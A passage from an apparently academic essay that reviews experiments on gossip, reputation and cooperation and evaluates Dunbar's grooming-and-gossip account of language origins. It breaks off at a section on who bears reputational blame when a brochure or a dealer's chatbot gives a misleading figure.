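Several sources can give better protection than one. Suppose that one dealer in five is dishonest, and that a neighbour warns people about 60 per cent of dishonest dealers and, wrongly, about 10 per cent of honest ones. After one warning, the chance that a dealer is dishonest rises from 20 to 60 per cent. After a second warning, from a neighbour with separate experience of him, it rises to 90 per cent. If the second neighbour is only repeating the first, it stays at 60 per cent. When people adopt each other's opinions, as in the gossip that Kawakatsu and colleagues describe, a second opinion therefore adds less the more a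 town has discussed the dealer.

Cross-checking may not keep gossip honest when a lot of money depends on reputation. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested it with 234 students in Budapest, who could send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players. Each student earned more if her reputation was better than those of her assigned rivals, and gossip about rivals was more negative than other gossip. When some students could ask a second person about the same player, this bias disappeared if little money depended on reputation, but not if ten times as much did. Cross-checking did not increase cooperation either. Students cooperated 31 per cent of the time when they could cross-check, and 42 per cent of the time when they had neither cross-checking nor the study's other safeguard, a chance to return gossip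 to the person who sent it.

The remaining safeguard is to punish slander. Suppose a rival could win the taxi company's business, worth 900 dollars, by making up a story. If people trace one false story in five to its author, the penalty must exceed 4,500 dollars to deter him. But if the town also wrongly blames one truthful critic in ten, a neighbour who warns others about a dishonest dealer loses 450 dollars on average. A penalty large enough to deter rivals may therefore silence honest witnesses, who have nothing to gain from speaking.

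The subject of a negative story is a particularly bad judge of whether it is slander. Wu and colleagues note that people who find out who spread such a story about them may punish or ostracise the gossiper. A dishonest dealer has as much reason to do this as an honest one, so fear of retaliation discourages true stories as well as false ones. Odouard and Price offset this by punishing silence too, which works in their model because observers know what each player has seen. In a town, people may not know that a neighbour had anything to report.

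### Where the regress ends

Odouard and Price's model solves part of the problem because the same loss of help deters selfish acts, false tags and false tags about other people's tags, so each new level of gossip doesn't need a new kind of punishment. But the regress ends in the model because observers see what really happened and gain nothing by misreporting it. For gossip among rivals, the problem becomes finding such an observer.

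Some rumours are easy to check. The taxi company can settle one about fuel economy by filling the tank and driving. After that it doesn't matter who started the rumour or why, and whoever invented it risks his own reputation. A story that the dealer privately boasted about cheating customers can't be tested this way, so a careful slanderer will prefer that kind of story, just as a dishonest dealer prefers claims that nobody can check.

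Even if nobody can check a story, the motive to lie may weaken with each person who judges the one before. The rival stands to gain 900 dollars by slandering the dealer. A neighbour who says whether the rival's story was fair might have only 90 dollars at stake, and someone who judges whether the neighbour was fair only 9. Many people would not lie for 9 dollars, so the chain of judges could stop there even if nobody saw the sale. This works only if the judges are outsiders to the quarrel. If the town has split into friends of the dealer and friends of the rival, each new judge has about as much at stake as the last, and asking more people only shows which side each of them is on.

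## What experiments on gossip have found

Models of gossip assume that people believe much of what they hear, act on it, and behave better when others may talk about them. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly by paying students to play games in which they can help or exploit one another and then write about what they saw.

### Acting on gossip

Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, describes an experiment he had published with three colleagues the year before. They had 126 students in Germany and Austria play a donation game in groups of nine. Each student started with 10 euros, and a donor could give up 1.25 euros so that the recipient got 2 euros. In the first six rounds, donors saw the recipient's earlier decisions and helped 66 per cent of the time. Each student then saw the record of someone they had never played with and wrote a comment of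 up to 50 characters, knowing that a later donor might have no other information about that person.

People who had helped more often received more favourable comments. Readers generally understood, though only roughly, which comments were meant kindly. The writer's rating of a comment accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in readers' ratings.

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, ran a second experiment with 132 students and the same payoffs. This time donors sometimes read three comments by different people. The table shows how often donors helped a recipient who had helped one time out of six or all six times, calculated from lines the researchers fitted to their results.

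| What the donor knew | First experiment, recipient helped once | First experiment, recipient helped six times | Second experiment, recipient helped once | Second experiment, recipient helped six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six decisions | 36% | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 50% | 60% | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | not tested | not tested | 16% | 84% |

In the first experiment, donors who read a single comment treated generous and selfish recipients so similarly that the difference may be due to chance. Sommerfeld and colleagues think this is because some writers had seen only two of the six decisions and readers couldn't tell which writers those were. In the second experiment, every writer had seen all six. Three comments then made donors distinguish more sharply between generous and selfish recipients than the full record did, perhaps because people prefer not to contradict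 a judgment others have already made. After three comments, the recipient's record accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in helping, but that figure describes six group averages, not individual decisions.

Gossip also swayed people who already had the facts. In some rounds of the first experiment, donors saw all six of the recipient's decisions and a comment planted by the researchers. The instructions said the comment was about those same decisions, so it added no information, and Sommerfeld expected donors to ignore it. But donors helped 75 per cent of the time after praise such as "generous player!", 50 per cent after an insult such as "nasty miser", and 62 per cent with no comment. About 35 per cent of the students helped after praise and refused after an insult. Another 9 per cent did the reverse, so some of the switching was probably chance. A car dealer may therefore lose customers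 who have seen accurate fuel figures if a rival calls him a cheat.

Information about a comment's writer made less difference. In other rounds, donors read a student's comment about the recipient and a planted remark about the student who wrote it. The remark had no detectable effect, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect as strong as the planted comments had. This counts somewhat against the idea that listeners protect themselves by considering who is talking. But the remarks concerned the writer's generosity, not honesty or motives. In the Budapest experiment that tested cross-checking, Samu and Takács found that students gave little or no weight to a negative message if they thought badly of its sender.

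A single false comment has less influence when people can compare it with others. In the second experiment, donors who read planted comments helped 71 per cent of the time after two positive and one negative, 47 per cent after one of each, and 32 per cent after one positive and two negative. In a 2006 study by Nicole Hess and Edward Hagen, people found a piece of workplace gossip more believable when they read it from more sources, up to four. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021), a review, cites that study as evidence that people give more credit to independent sources. But if a liar had two friends willing to repeat a false story, their comments could still outweigh one honest report.

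Children seem to learn to act on gossip gradually. *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which seven-year-olds took gossip into account when sharing with others, but only if it was negative. Five-year-olds did not act on gossip at all.

### The threat of being talked about

Gossip can also change the behaviour of the people it might be about. Piazza and Bering (2008), in *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game*, asked people to divide money between themselves and an anonymous recipient. They told half of the participants that the recipient would discuss the decision with a third person, and those participants gave more.

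Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested the same threat in a public goods game. Each of four players gets 10 points, worth 2.5 cents each, and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers double and share equally among the four. A player gets back only half a point for each point contributed, but if everyone contributes everything, all four end up with 20 points instead of 10.

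The 216 participants played three versions of the game, each lasting six rounds, with new partners every round. In the basic version, players saw what their partners had contributed but could not pass it on. In the second, each player could send a note about one partner to the people that partner would play with next. In the third, recipients of the notes could also vote anonymously to exclude one person from the coming round.

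| Version | Average contribution over six rounds, out of 60 | Average contribution in the first round, out of 10 | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 | Fell |
| Notes | 29.8 | 6.0 | Fell |
| Notes and exclusion | 42.9 | 6.8 | Rose |

Contributions were higher in the first round, before anyone had written a note, so the threat alone had some effect. Players used more than 80 per cent of their chances to gossip and were more likely to write about those who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The third version reached its total even though excluded players counted as contributing nothing. Players who returned after an exclusion contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded.

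Exclusion works well here partly because the remaining players lose little by it. When a group excluded someone, Feinberg and colleagues multiplied the remaining players' fund by 1.5 instead of 2. Suppose three players contribute 10 points each and the fourth contributes nothing. The fund grows from 30 to 60, and each player receives 15. Without the fourth player it grows to 45, and each of the three still receives 15. Since they lose nothing by excluding a complete free rider, none of them has a reason to leave the exclusion to the others. If the fourth player would have contributed 5 points, however, each of them would lose 2.5 points by excluding him.

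Paying to punish is less attractive than gossiping. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared the two in an online public goods game of four rounds with 265 participants. Some could send free notes about group members to those members' future partners, some could pay one point to take three from a group member, some could do both, and some could do neither. Players contributed an average of 7.4 points a round when gossip was possible and 6.4 when it was not, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They contributed 7.2 points when punishment was possible and 6.6 when it was not. That difference could easily be chance, although punishment seemed to have more effect in the last two rounds.

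The effect on earnings was clearer. The table shows the average number of points each player earned over the four rounds, calculated from the reported averages and differences.

| | Players could not punish | Players could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Players could not gossip | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Players could gossip | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Gossip alone added only about 3 points. Its larger effect was to limit the damage from punishment, partly because people who could gossip punished less. Participants later played a trust game without gossip, in which one player entrusts points to another, who decides how much to return. People who had earlier been able to gossip entrusted 7.9 points on average and returned 40 per cent, compared with 6.4 points and 32 per cent for those who had not. Earlier punishment made no detectable difference.

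Four rounds may be too few to show the full value of punishment. Sending a note in the experiment was also free, whereas a real accusation can make an enemy. Still, the results suggest that gossip can achieve much of what paid punishment does. Guala doubts that paid punishment is common outside the laboratory.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* points out that many of these studies compare gossip with having no information about other players, so any improvement might come from any source of reputation, not from gossip in particular. The paper's simulation compared gossip with first-hand experience instead. When players met at random, truthful gossip produced no more cooperation than first-hand experience did. Gossip that always called others selfish, or that players used only to complain about bad partners, produced less. Sommerfeld's two experiments did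 compare gossip with direct observation of people's records, and a single comment guided donors worse than the record in the first experiment but not in the second.

### When lying pays

Most players in these experiments had nothing to gain by lying. In an experiment by Dietmar Fehr and Matthias Sutter, 75 per cent of messages were truthful, 7 per cent were untruthful and the rest were unclear, but participants had no good reason to lie. Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their design was "a benign world" without incentives to cheat.

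Fonseca and Peters (2018), in *Will any gossip do?*, studied whether inaccurate gossip still supports trust. Investors could entrust money to an agent, who decided how much to return. Each investor then wrote a message describing what the agent had received and returned, which the agent's next investor could read. Cooperation was lower when the researchers distorted the messages than when investors received accurate summaries. When participants chose to lie, however, cooperation improved.

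The difference makes sense if the lies pointed readers in the right direction. Most of the liars exaggerated how well or badly an agent had behaved, either to punish untrustworthy agents or to help the reader. Fonseca and Peters suggest that inaccurate gossip does harm if it stops people from choosing partners based on what they hear, or stops those partners from expecting them to. Suppose a dealer promises that a car will do 25 miles per gallon when it does 20. A customer who claims he promised 30 is lying, but the next buyer is still right to be wary of the dealer.

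*Truth, Lies, and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) reports a later experiment in which some participants competed with each other. They lied twice as often as the others, but still mostly to help the reader of the gossip, and trust hardly changed. The researchers later removed from their analysis 40 lies about agents whom investors had avoided, because it was unclear whether these lies made the agents look better or worse. They consider the results stronger without those lies.

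Lying can also help players who want others to choose them. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) had 160 students in Valencia play two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four. After each block, the students had five minutes to message one another that a certain player had or had not cooperated, starting each message with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that". At the end, two randomly chosen leaders picked teams for a final round with higher returns. In the competitive version, only the team that contributed more got paid for that round.

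Students contributed more in the competitive version, but much of the gossip was false in both versions. Of the messages that began "I know that", about 62 per cent were true, 22 per cent contradicted what the sender had seen, and 16 per cent were about players the sender had never played with. Of the messages that began "Someone told me that", 39 per cent were false. This supports the researchers' prediction that people would attribute their lies to others, because a speaker who only repeats a story is harder to hold responsible for it.

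Competition did not change the overall share of true or false messages. In the competitive version, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of true messages. Giardini, Vilone and colleagues explain this by saying that generous players need an accurate reputation system to benefit from their generosity, while selfish players gain when nobody knows what to believe. But across both versions, contributions accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in truthfulness, so a player's generosity was a poor guide to whether to believe them.

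### Gains that did not last

Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, tested whether people would cooperate more if a good reputation were scarce or earned them money. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. After five rounds without communication, players could send happy, neutral or sad faces about others and give each a private reputation score from 0 to 100. In some versions, each player had limited points to distribute among the others. In some versions, a higher score also earned a player more money.

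| Reputation scores | Cooperation before gossip | Cooperation in the first round with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, unpaid | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited, paid | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Limited, unpaid | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Limited, paid | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the increase in the last row was statistically significant. In all four versions, cooperation later fell back to its original level or below. Most gossip matched what senders had seen, but when scores were both limited and paid, people spoke less well of players with high scores than they did in the other versions. Samu and colleagues consider this a sign that players were disparaging their competitors.

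They also found that a player with a good score who refused to cooperate with someone who had a bad score usually kept a good score, though it dropped somewhat. This falls between image scoring and rules that fully excuse such justified refusals.

In the Budapest experiment by Samu and Takács, cooperation also rose when students began to gossip, from 39 to 52 per cent, but fell to 30 per cent by the last round. Letting students return gossip to the person who had sent it, which might have built trust, made no real difference, with cooperation at 40 per cent when they could do so and 42 per cent when they could not. Students cooperated 44 per cent of the time when a lot of money depended on their reputation and 32 per cent when little did. Competition for reputation therefore encouraged cooperation, although students also gossiped more negatively about their rivals.

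Students also lowered a player's score by about 4 points out of 100 when that player could have sent them a message and didn't. A negative message lowered its subject's score by about 5 points. Odouard and Price's model relies on a penalty for silence, and the experiment shows that people will impose one when they can see that somebody has passed up a chance to gossip.

Together, these studies suggest that gossip has a more lasting effect when people risk being left out of future groups. In the Budapest study and in Feinberg and colleagues' version without exclusion, listeners could respond to bad gossip only by cooperating less, and cooperation declined over time. When players could exclude others, contributions rose. In Valencia, where players expected a leader to choose teams, contributions did not collapse towards the end. The comparison is rough because the games, payoffs and participants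 differed, but it suggests that gossip may protect buyers better when they can choose among several dealers than when there is only one.

### Gossip in daily life

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't check whether gossip is true. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, a 2021 study by Terence Dores Cruz and colleagues, recorded the gossip people sent and received in daily life, including what it was about, how true they thought it was, and whether it changed their opinion of the person discussed. Studying everyday gossip avoids the artificial rules of money games, but people who believe a slander will report it as true.

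Sommerfeld's thesis reviews other field studies that support parts of the theory. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed Californian ranchers and concluded in a 1991 book that gossip enforced their community's norms. Another study found that people strongly disapprove of gossip that serves the gossiper instead of the group. This disapproval might restrain a rival dealer whose motive is obvious. But research on conversation has found that listeners rarely challenge a judgment about an absent person, so a false judgment may go uncorrected.

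A 2002 study by Francis McAndrew and Megan Milenkovic fits the idea that people gossip in their own interest. Participants were especially likely to pass on bad news about high-status people and good news about friends. If people in a town select news this way, they could form a wrong opinion of the dealer without anyone lying.

### From generosity to honesty

Most of these experiments measured how much money people contributed, gave away or returned. But the argument that gossip keeps cheap talk honest depends on people lying less when they expect others to hear about it. Generosity may be a poor guide to honesty. In Feinberg and colleagues' game, players saw exactly what each partner had contributed, whereas lies often go undetected.

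The evidence on lying is mainly about lies in the gossip itself, and it is less encouraging than the evidence on contributions. In Valencia, the chance of being chosen for a team made people more generous but did not reduce the overall share of false messages. Peters and Fonseca found that competition doubled the number of lies. In these games, a player's reputation depended mainly on generosity, so a liar who contributed plenty could still look like a good partner.

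People may also fail to act on dishonesty that they notice. Fonseca and Peters (2021), in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, found that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not treat honest gossipers any better. If so, enforcement is weak even when lies are detected, because a liar loses nothing if listeners treat him like everybody else.

A more direct test would give sellers private information about something they are selling and let them describe it to buyers. Some buyers could then write notes to the seller's next customers, and the researchers would compare how often sellers lied with and without the notes. Sellers would need to make some claims that buyers could later check, such as a car's fuel consumption, and others that they couldn't, such as how careful its previous owner was. Otherwise the experiment might show a drop in lies that buyers could check and miss any increase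 in lies that they couldn't.

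## The grooming-and-gossip account of language origins

Robin Dunbar, a British evolutionary psychologist, has argued that gossip helps to explain why humans have language. In his account, early humans came to live in groups too large to hold together by grooming, as monkeys and apes do, and language evolved to hold them together instead. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of Neocortex Size, Group Size and Language in Humans*, based the argument on two statistical patterns in other primates, one linking neocortex size to group size and the other linking group size to time spent grooming.

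### Why grooming would take too long

Monkeys and apes groom one another by picking through each other's fur. They groom mainly a few allies, who help them when others in the group harass them. An animal in a larger group faces more harassment, so it needs its allies more and spends more of the day grooming them.

Dunbar's explanation for the size of the groups is that keeping track of many changing relationships takes brainpower. He compared 36 genera of primates by their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, divided by the volume of the rest. Genera with a higher ratio live in larger groups, and the ratio accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. If N is the average group size and CR the neocortex ratio, the line that best fits the data is

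log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log CR.

The human neocortex takes up about 1,007 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, which makes CR about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, so log N is about 2.170 and N is 147.8. This figure, rounded to 150, became famous as Dunbar's number.

Dunbar fitted another line to 22 species of monkeys and apes from Africa and Asia. If G is the percentage of the day that the animals spend grooming,

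G = −0.772 + 0.287 × N.

By this equation, members of a group of 147.8 would have to groom for almost 42 per cent of the day, or about five hours out of twelve. The highest figure Dunbar found for any primate was 18.9 per cent, in one group of baboons. He thought no primate could spend more than about 20 per cent of the day grooming, because animals also have to find food. At that limit, grooming could hold together a group of only about 72.

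Talk takes less time than grooming because a speaker can gather food while talking and can address several people at once, whereas a groomer has both hands busy with one partner. Dunbar calculated that human groups of 147.8 are 2.76 times as large as chimpanzee groups, which average 53.5 members, so a speaker should reach about 2.8 listeners for the one partner that a groomer reaches. At that rate, talk would take about 15 per cent of people's time instead of the 42 per cent needed for grooming, close to what the equation gives for chimpanzees.

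Conversations should then involve about 3.8 people. When Dunbar and Neil Duncan observed conversations in a university refectory, the number taking part levelled off at about 3.4, and larger parties split into separate conversations. But this agreement is weak evidence for the account, because the limited distance voices carry would keep conversations small in any spoken language, whatever it evolved for. Dunbar himself cites research in which people stopped conversing comfortably once their noses were more than 1.7 metres apart, which limits a circle of people standing shoulder to shoulder to about five.

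### Bonding people and exposing cheats

Dunbar suggested two ways talk could hold a large group together. Talk may bond people simply because they spend time together, and he pointed out that much conversation is trivial or formulaic. It may also carry news about absent people, so that everyone can learn how others behave without having watched them.

Gossip can expose cheats. *On the reliability of unreliable information* (Mitchell, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) discusses a 1993 model by the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, which considers free riders who exploit one partner and then move on to another who knows nothing about them. This is easier in large groups. In a group of 148, a free rider who cheats a new person each day can cheat all 147 others if nobody talks. But if everyone who knows about him tells three people a day who haven't yet heard, four people know by the end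 of the first day, 20 by the end of the second and 84 by the end of the third. The news reaches everybody on the fourth day, when he has cheated only four people.

People can bond with hardly any words, and whether or not what they say is true. But to expose a free rider, a speaker has to say who did what, when and where, and listeners have to believe it. David-Barrett and Dunbar (2016), in *Language as a coordination tool evolves slowly*, argue that nobody can convey these details without some form of language.

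Only exposure threatens a liar with a loss, because neighbours can warn each other about his lies as well as his failure to share food. Bonding may still help indirectly, because people who spend hours talking to each other are likely to gain a stake in each other's welfare, which gives them a reason to be truthful.

### What people actually talk about

Dunbar reasoned that if language evolved for social purposes, people should spend much of their talk on social matters. In his 1993 figures from a university refectory, 38 per cent of conversation was about personal relationships and another 24 per cent about personal experiences. For *Human conversational behavior* (1997), Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan eavesdropped on 45 conversations in public places and noted the topic every 30 seconds. Social topics took up about two-thirds of the time.

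Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025), in *How much conversation content is actually social*, point out that over three-quarters of those conversations took place in two university cafeterias, in Liverpool and London, and that a single listener classified each one on the spot. Their own study, which Dunbar co-authored, used transcripts of 535 informal Polish conversations recorded in private and public places. Two people independently classified each of about 275,000 lines. In the lines on which they agreed, 85 per cent of the content was social.

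This figure depends heavily on what counts as social. Szala and colleagues counted any line about a person, including "you just took my sweater". In an earlier study they left out personal experiences and got a share of only 50.9 per cent.

| Conversations | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| British university refectory, 1993 | Personal relationships only | 38% |
| The same | Relationships and personal experiences | 62% |
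| 45 British conversations, 1997 | Social topics | about 67% |
| Iranian conversations, 2017 | Social topics | 76% |
| Polish conversations, earlier study | Social topics without personal experiences | 50.9% |
| Polish conversations, 2025 | Any line about people | 85% |
| The same | Lines about absent acquaintances | 30% |

Szala and colleagues discarded the 29 per cent of lines on which their two coders disagreed about whether the content was social. Even if none of those lines were social, talk about people would still make up 61 per cent of all the lines.

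The last row comes closest to gossip, but little of that talk exposes anyone. Foster reports in *Research on Gossip* that critical remarks about third parties took up less than 5 per cent of the time in the 1997 conversations. In the Polish study, one line about an absent acquaintance is a suggestion to look at a man's online profile to see where he is from.

The small share of criticism in conversation doesn't refute the idea that gossip exposes cheats, because a little might be enough. Someone who talks for three hours a day and spends 5 per cent of that time criticising absent people does so for about an hour a week, which is ample time to warn friends about a cheat. There will also be less to criticise if people behave well because they expect others to talk. The high share of social talk gives the idea only weak support, though, since people mostly talk about themselves and those present.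 Szala and colleagues note that people also shade what they say about themselves to look better, so much social talk involves the conflict of interest that makes cheap talk hard to believe.

Hunter-gatherers' conversations better support the idea of gossip as a sanction. Szala and colleagues cite Polly Wiessner's 2014 study of 174 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, in which much of the talk concerned how economic matters and gossip regulate people's relations. Like the refectory studies, however, it describes how people use a language they already have.

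In 2006, Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Dunbar tested for a bias in memory by passing short texts along chains of people, each of whom wrote down what they remembered for the next person to read. Information about relationships between people survived better than information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment, but ordinary social events survived as well as juicy gossip. The experiment didn't show a special memory for cheats. People seem to remember social life in general well, which a bonding account and an exposure account would both predict.

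None of this evidence shows when the interest in other people began. In *The functions of grooming and language*, a commentary printed with the 1993 paper, Hauser, Gardner and colleagues (1993) accepted that people use language to manage many relationships, but replied that it need not have evolved for that purpose. People who had acquired language for hunting or for teaching their children would presumably have gossiped too.

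### How firm the number is

Dunbar had to extrapolate well beyond his data to get his estimate, because the human neocortex ratio is about 50 per cent higher than that of any other primate. He acknowledged that statisticians frown on this, described his purpose as exploratory, and gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100.2 to 231.1. Other measures of brain size produced estimates from 107.6 to 248.6.

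Later analyses found a much wider range. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, used newer statistical methods and more than one dataset, and got what they call "wildly different numbers". The 95 per cent interval ran from 4 to 520 people with one method and from 2 to 336 with another.

Dunbar (2021) responded in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts* that observed communities of hunter-gatherers do average almost exactly 150 people. He also objected to his critics' way of fitting the line. The critics answered in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that his preferred method exaggerates the slope and doesn't give 150 anyway. On their data it gave 289.8, or 404.1 if they included only monkeys and apes. They offered these figures as further evidence that the approach doesn't work, not as better estimates.

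The uncertainty matters for the origin of language because Dunbar's argument depends on grooming taking more time than people could spare. The table shows the results of his grooming equation for several estimates of human group size.

| Estimated group size | Where the estimate comes from | Share of the day needed for grooming |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Hauser and colleagues, raw data | 16% |
| 71.5 | Hauser and colleagues, logarithms | 20% |
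| 147.8 | Dunbar's 1993 paper | 42% |
| 289.8 | Dunbar's preferred method on the 2021 data | 82% |
| 404.1 | The same, monkeys and apes only | 115% |

Hauser and colleagues got their lower figures by using the size of sleeping groups, instead of foraging groups, for prosimians such as lemurs. By those estimates, people could have groomed one another within the 20 per cent limit and would not have needed language to save time. By the highest estimate, grooming would have taken more time than there is in a day.

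Dunbar's evidence from real communities doesn't depend on the regression line. In 1993 he found reliable counts for intermediate groups, such as villages and clans, in nine small-scale societies. These groups averaged 148.4 people, between camps of about 38 and tribes of about 1,155. But he was checking whether any kind of group matched his prediction, and having three sizes to choose from made a match more likely.

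Among his examples, the Hutterites, who farm communally in North America, bear most directly on enforcement. They told researchers that once a community grows much beyond 150 people, peer pressure alone can no longer control members' behavior. They would rather split the community than create a police force. This suggests that informal sanctions weaken as groups grow, whatever role neocortex size plays.

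There are also doubts about whether brains limit group size at all. Harcourt, in *Brains, grouping and language*, noted that fruit-eating primates have both larger brains and larger groups than leaf-eaters, so diet might explain why the two go together. He also cited a study in which a researcher threw a peanut between two macaques. In groups of up to 300, the monkeys were confident about whether to go for it, as if each knew the other and which of them would win. They hesitated only in larger groups. Harcourt conceded that knowing who would win a peanut is easier than maintaining a friendship, but 300 is far above the limit Dunbar proposed for any primate.

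The idea that talk exposes cheats could hold even if the number 150 is wrong. It requires only that people can't watch everybody in their group, and a free rider with 100 possible victims would do nearly as well as one with 147.

### What talk gives up

An animal that grooms another for an hour can't spend that hour feeding or grooming others, so its partner can take the grooming as evidence of real commitment. Hauser and colleagues argued that grooming may strengthen bonds for this reason, and that language is a poor substitute because talking takes little effort and makes cheats harder to detect. The anthropologist Camilla Power made the same argument in a 1998 critique of Dunbar's account.

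The objection applies to the same feature that makes talk efficient. An hour of grooming gives one partner a full hour, while an hour of conversation with three listeners takes 20 minutes of the speaker's time for each, and less if she gathers food at the same time. Because she spends less time on each listener, talk is weaker evidence of her commitment, and she could keep up three friendships without being sincere in any of them.

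Harcourt added that grooming is clearly directed at one individual, while a call or a remark may reach anyone within earshot. If animals cooperate by returning favours, they have to know who did them a favour.

Dunbar's paper offers a partial reply. He conceded that people who want very close relationships turn to touch, which has all the limits of grooming, and he cited research suggesting that people can sustain only about 10 to 12 very intense relationships. On this view, people still maintain their closest relationships through touch and use talk for the rest, where a weaker sign of commitment may be enough. Another reply is that a later penalty can keep even cheap talk honest. For example, a false friend might lose her other friends once they find out. But someone would have to tell them, which early humans could do only if they already had language.

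A second weakness is that grooming may not need replacing in the way Dunbar's arithmetic implies. By his own account, animals in larger groups mostly spend more time on the same few allies, and Hauser and colleagues found no evidence that these animals groom more individuals. Talking to three listeners at once would help an animal that needed three times as many allies, but it is less clear that it would help one that needed to spend three times as long with each ally.

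One could rescue the bonding claim by supposing that early speakers said nothing that could be false. Sounds alone can apparently serve some of the functions of grooming. Geladas, monkeys that live in the Ethiopian highlands, exchange contact calls in closely synchronised bouts with some of the rhythm and melody of speech. Dunbar reports that they trade calls most with their closest companions. Their loose bands average about 110 members.

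But geladas bond through friendly noises without grammar or words for absent individuals. If such noises are enough to bond a group, the bonding claim explains why humans might have become noisy but not why they came to form sentences. Dunbar's answer was that geladas' large bands are less cohesive than human groups, so greater cohesion would have required something more. However, sentences mainly add information to friendly noise, and listeners have to believe that information.

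### Trust before gossip

Nettle, in *Language*, describes the difficulty as a paradox. People can rely on cheap talk only if others are already fairly cooperative. But indirect reciprocity, a popular explanation for human cooperation, works best when people can tell each other who has behaved badly, which takes language. Language and cooperation therefore each seem to require the other. Nettle credits Power with also asking how anyone would know that gossip wasn't malicious.

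Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, conclude that a signalling system that takes as little effort to use as language could have evolved only if communication was already mostly honest. Knight (2007), in *Language co-evolved with the rule of law*, describes two young male chimpanzees, Booee and Bruno, whom researchers taught American Sign Language in the 1970s. When one had some fruit, the other would sign for it, and the one with the fruit would usually run off with it. The signs were clear enough, but neither animal had any reason to respond to them. Knight infers that enforced rules and mutual trust had to come before speech. The chimpanzees were selfish rather than dishonest, though, so the example is better evidence about why requests fail than about false reports.

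Early speakers may not have lied much. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (2016), a review that defends social bonding as the original function of language, argues that lying came later and is still uncommon. It cites a survey of over 1,000 Americans who reported telling fewer than two lies a day on average, and 5 per cent of them told half of all the lies. But the review also suggests that people are honest because they fear for their reputations or expect sanctions. It bases this on a study of online dating in which about 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women misstated a physical characteristic, such as height or weight, but usually by only a little. Gossip may keep an established language honest without explaining why people trusted its first words. If fear of exposure keeps lies small and rare today, their rarity can't show how people behaved before anyone could spread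 the word about a liar.

The earliest words may have been honest without any social enforcement. Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, lists seven tests that an account of the original function of language should pass. The first is to explain why early language was honest, either because the speaker and the listener had no conflict of interest or because the listener could easily check what she heard. Another is to show that a language of about ten words was already useful. Gossip does badly on both tests, because a speaker often has something to gain from a story about a rival, the listener usually can't check it, and it is hard to say much about an absent person's conduct in ten words. An instruction such as "dig here" does better, because it takes only two words and the listener will soon know whether it was good advice.

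Among rival accounts of the first trusted words, Laland's starts from kinship and proposes that parents and other relatives used them to teach. *Ritual/Speech Coevolution* (Knight 1998) starts from collective ritual, and *Altruism, Status, and the Origin of Relevance* (Dessalles 1998) starts from the status that speakers win by saying something relevant. The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises the ability to share intentions.

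Dunbar has also explored an origin that doesn't depend on gossip. In David-Barrett and Dunbar's simulation, each member of a group starts with a random compass direction, which stands for any plan the group has to agree on. Members meet in pairs, and each moves halfway towards the direction she thinks the other gave. She may mishear it, and improving her hearing counts against her success. After a series of meetings, the group does better the more closely its members agree, and each member loses something by differing from the rest. In each generation, a near-copy of the most successful member replaces the least successful.

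In the simulation, precise communication evolved when being out of step did enough harm compared with the effort of hearing well. Otherwise, members left the coordinating to others, until communication was as imprecise as it could be. Nobody had to punish these free riders, because anyone who misunderstood the plan lost by it directly. The simulation leaves out lying, which is reasonable for this purpose because someone who wants to end up where the others are going has no motive to misdirect them. But David-Barrett and Dunbar point out that once people pass on what others have told them, they can lie about what they heard, and that such second-hand lies are harder to detect.

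Gossip could then have grown out of a language that people trusted for other purposes, provided that listeners could catch false stories. Nettle suggests that people in small communities kept track of each other's conduct by watching, and that language and cooperation then helped each other expand. He also thinks that language may have begun in small groups of close relatives, who had less reason to deceive one another. His first suggestion fits Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, in which a few onlookers sustained cooperation far better in small groups than in large ones.

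Witnesses would also have made it risky for early gossips to lie. If ten people in a group of 20 saw what happened, someone who tells a false story to three listeners chosen at random has about an 88 per cent chance of telling at least one witness. In a group of 100 with the same ten witnesses, the chance is only about 27 per cent. So gossip is easiest to check in small groups, where people can see most things for themselves, and hardest in the large groups that Dunbar thought gave rise to it. By the time listeners needed to hear about people they had never watched, they must already have had reasons to believe the speaker.

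## Whose reputation suffers when a product speaks falsely

A brochure or a chatbot on a dealer's website may give a car buyer a misleading figure. Neither has customers or friends to lose, so reputational punishment can keep their claims honest only if it reaches someone who decides what the brochure or chatbot says, and that depends on whom buyers blame.

### Reputations that belong to a name

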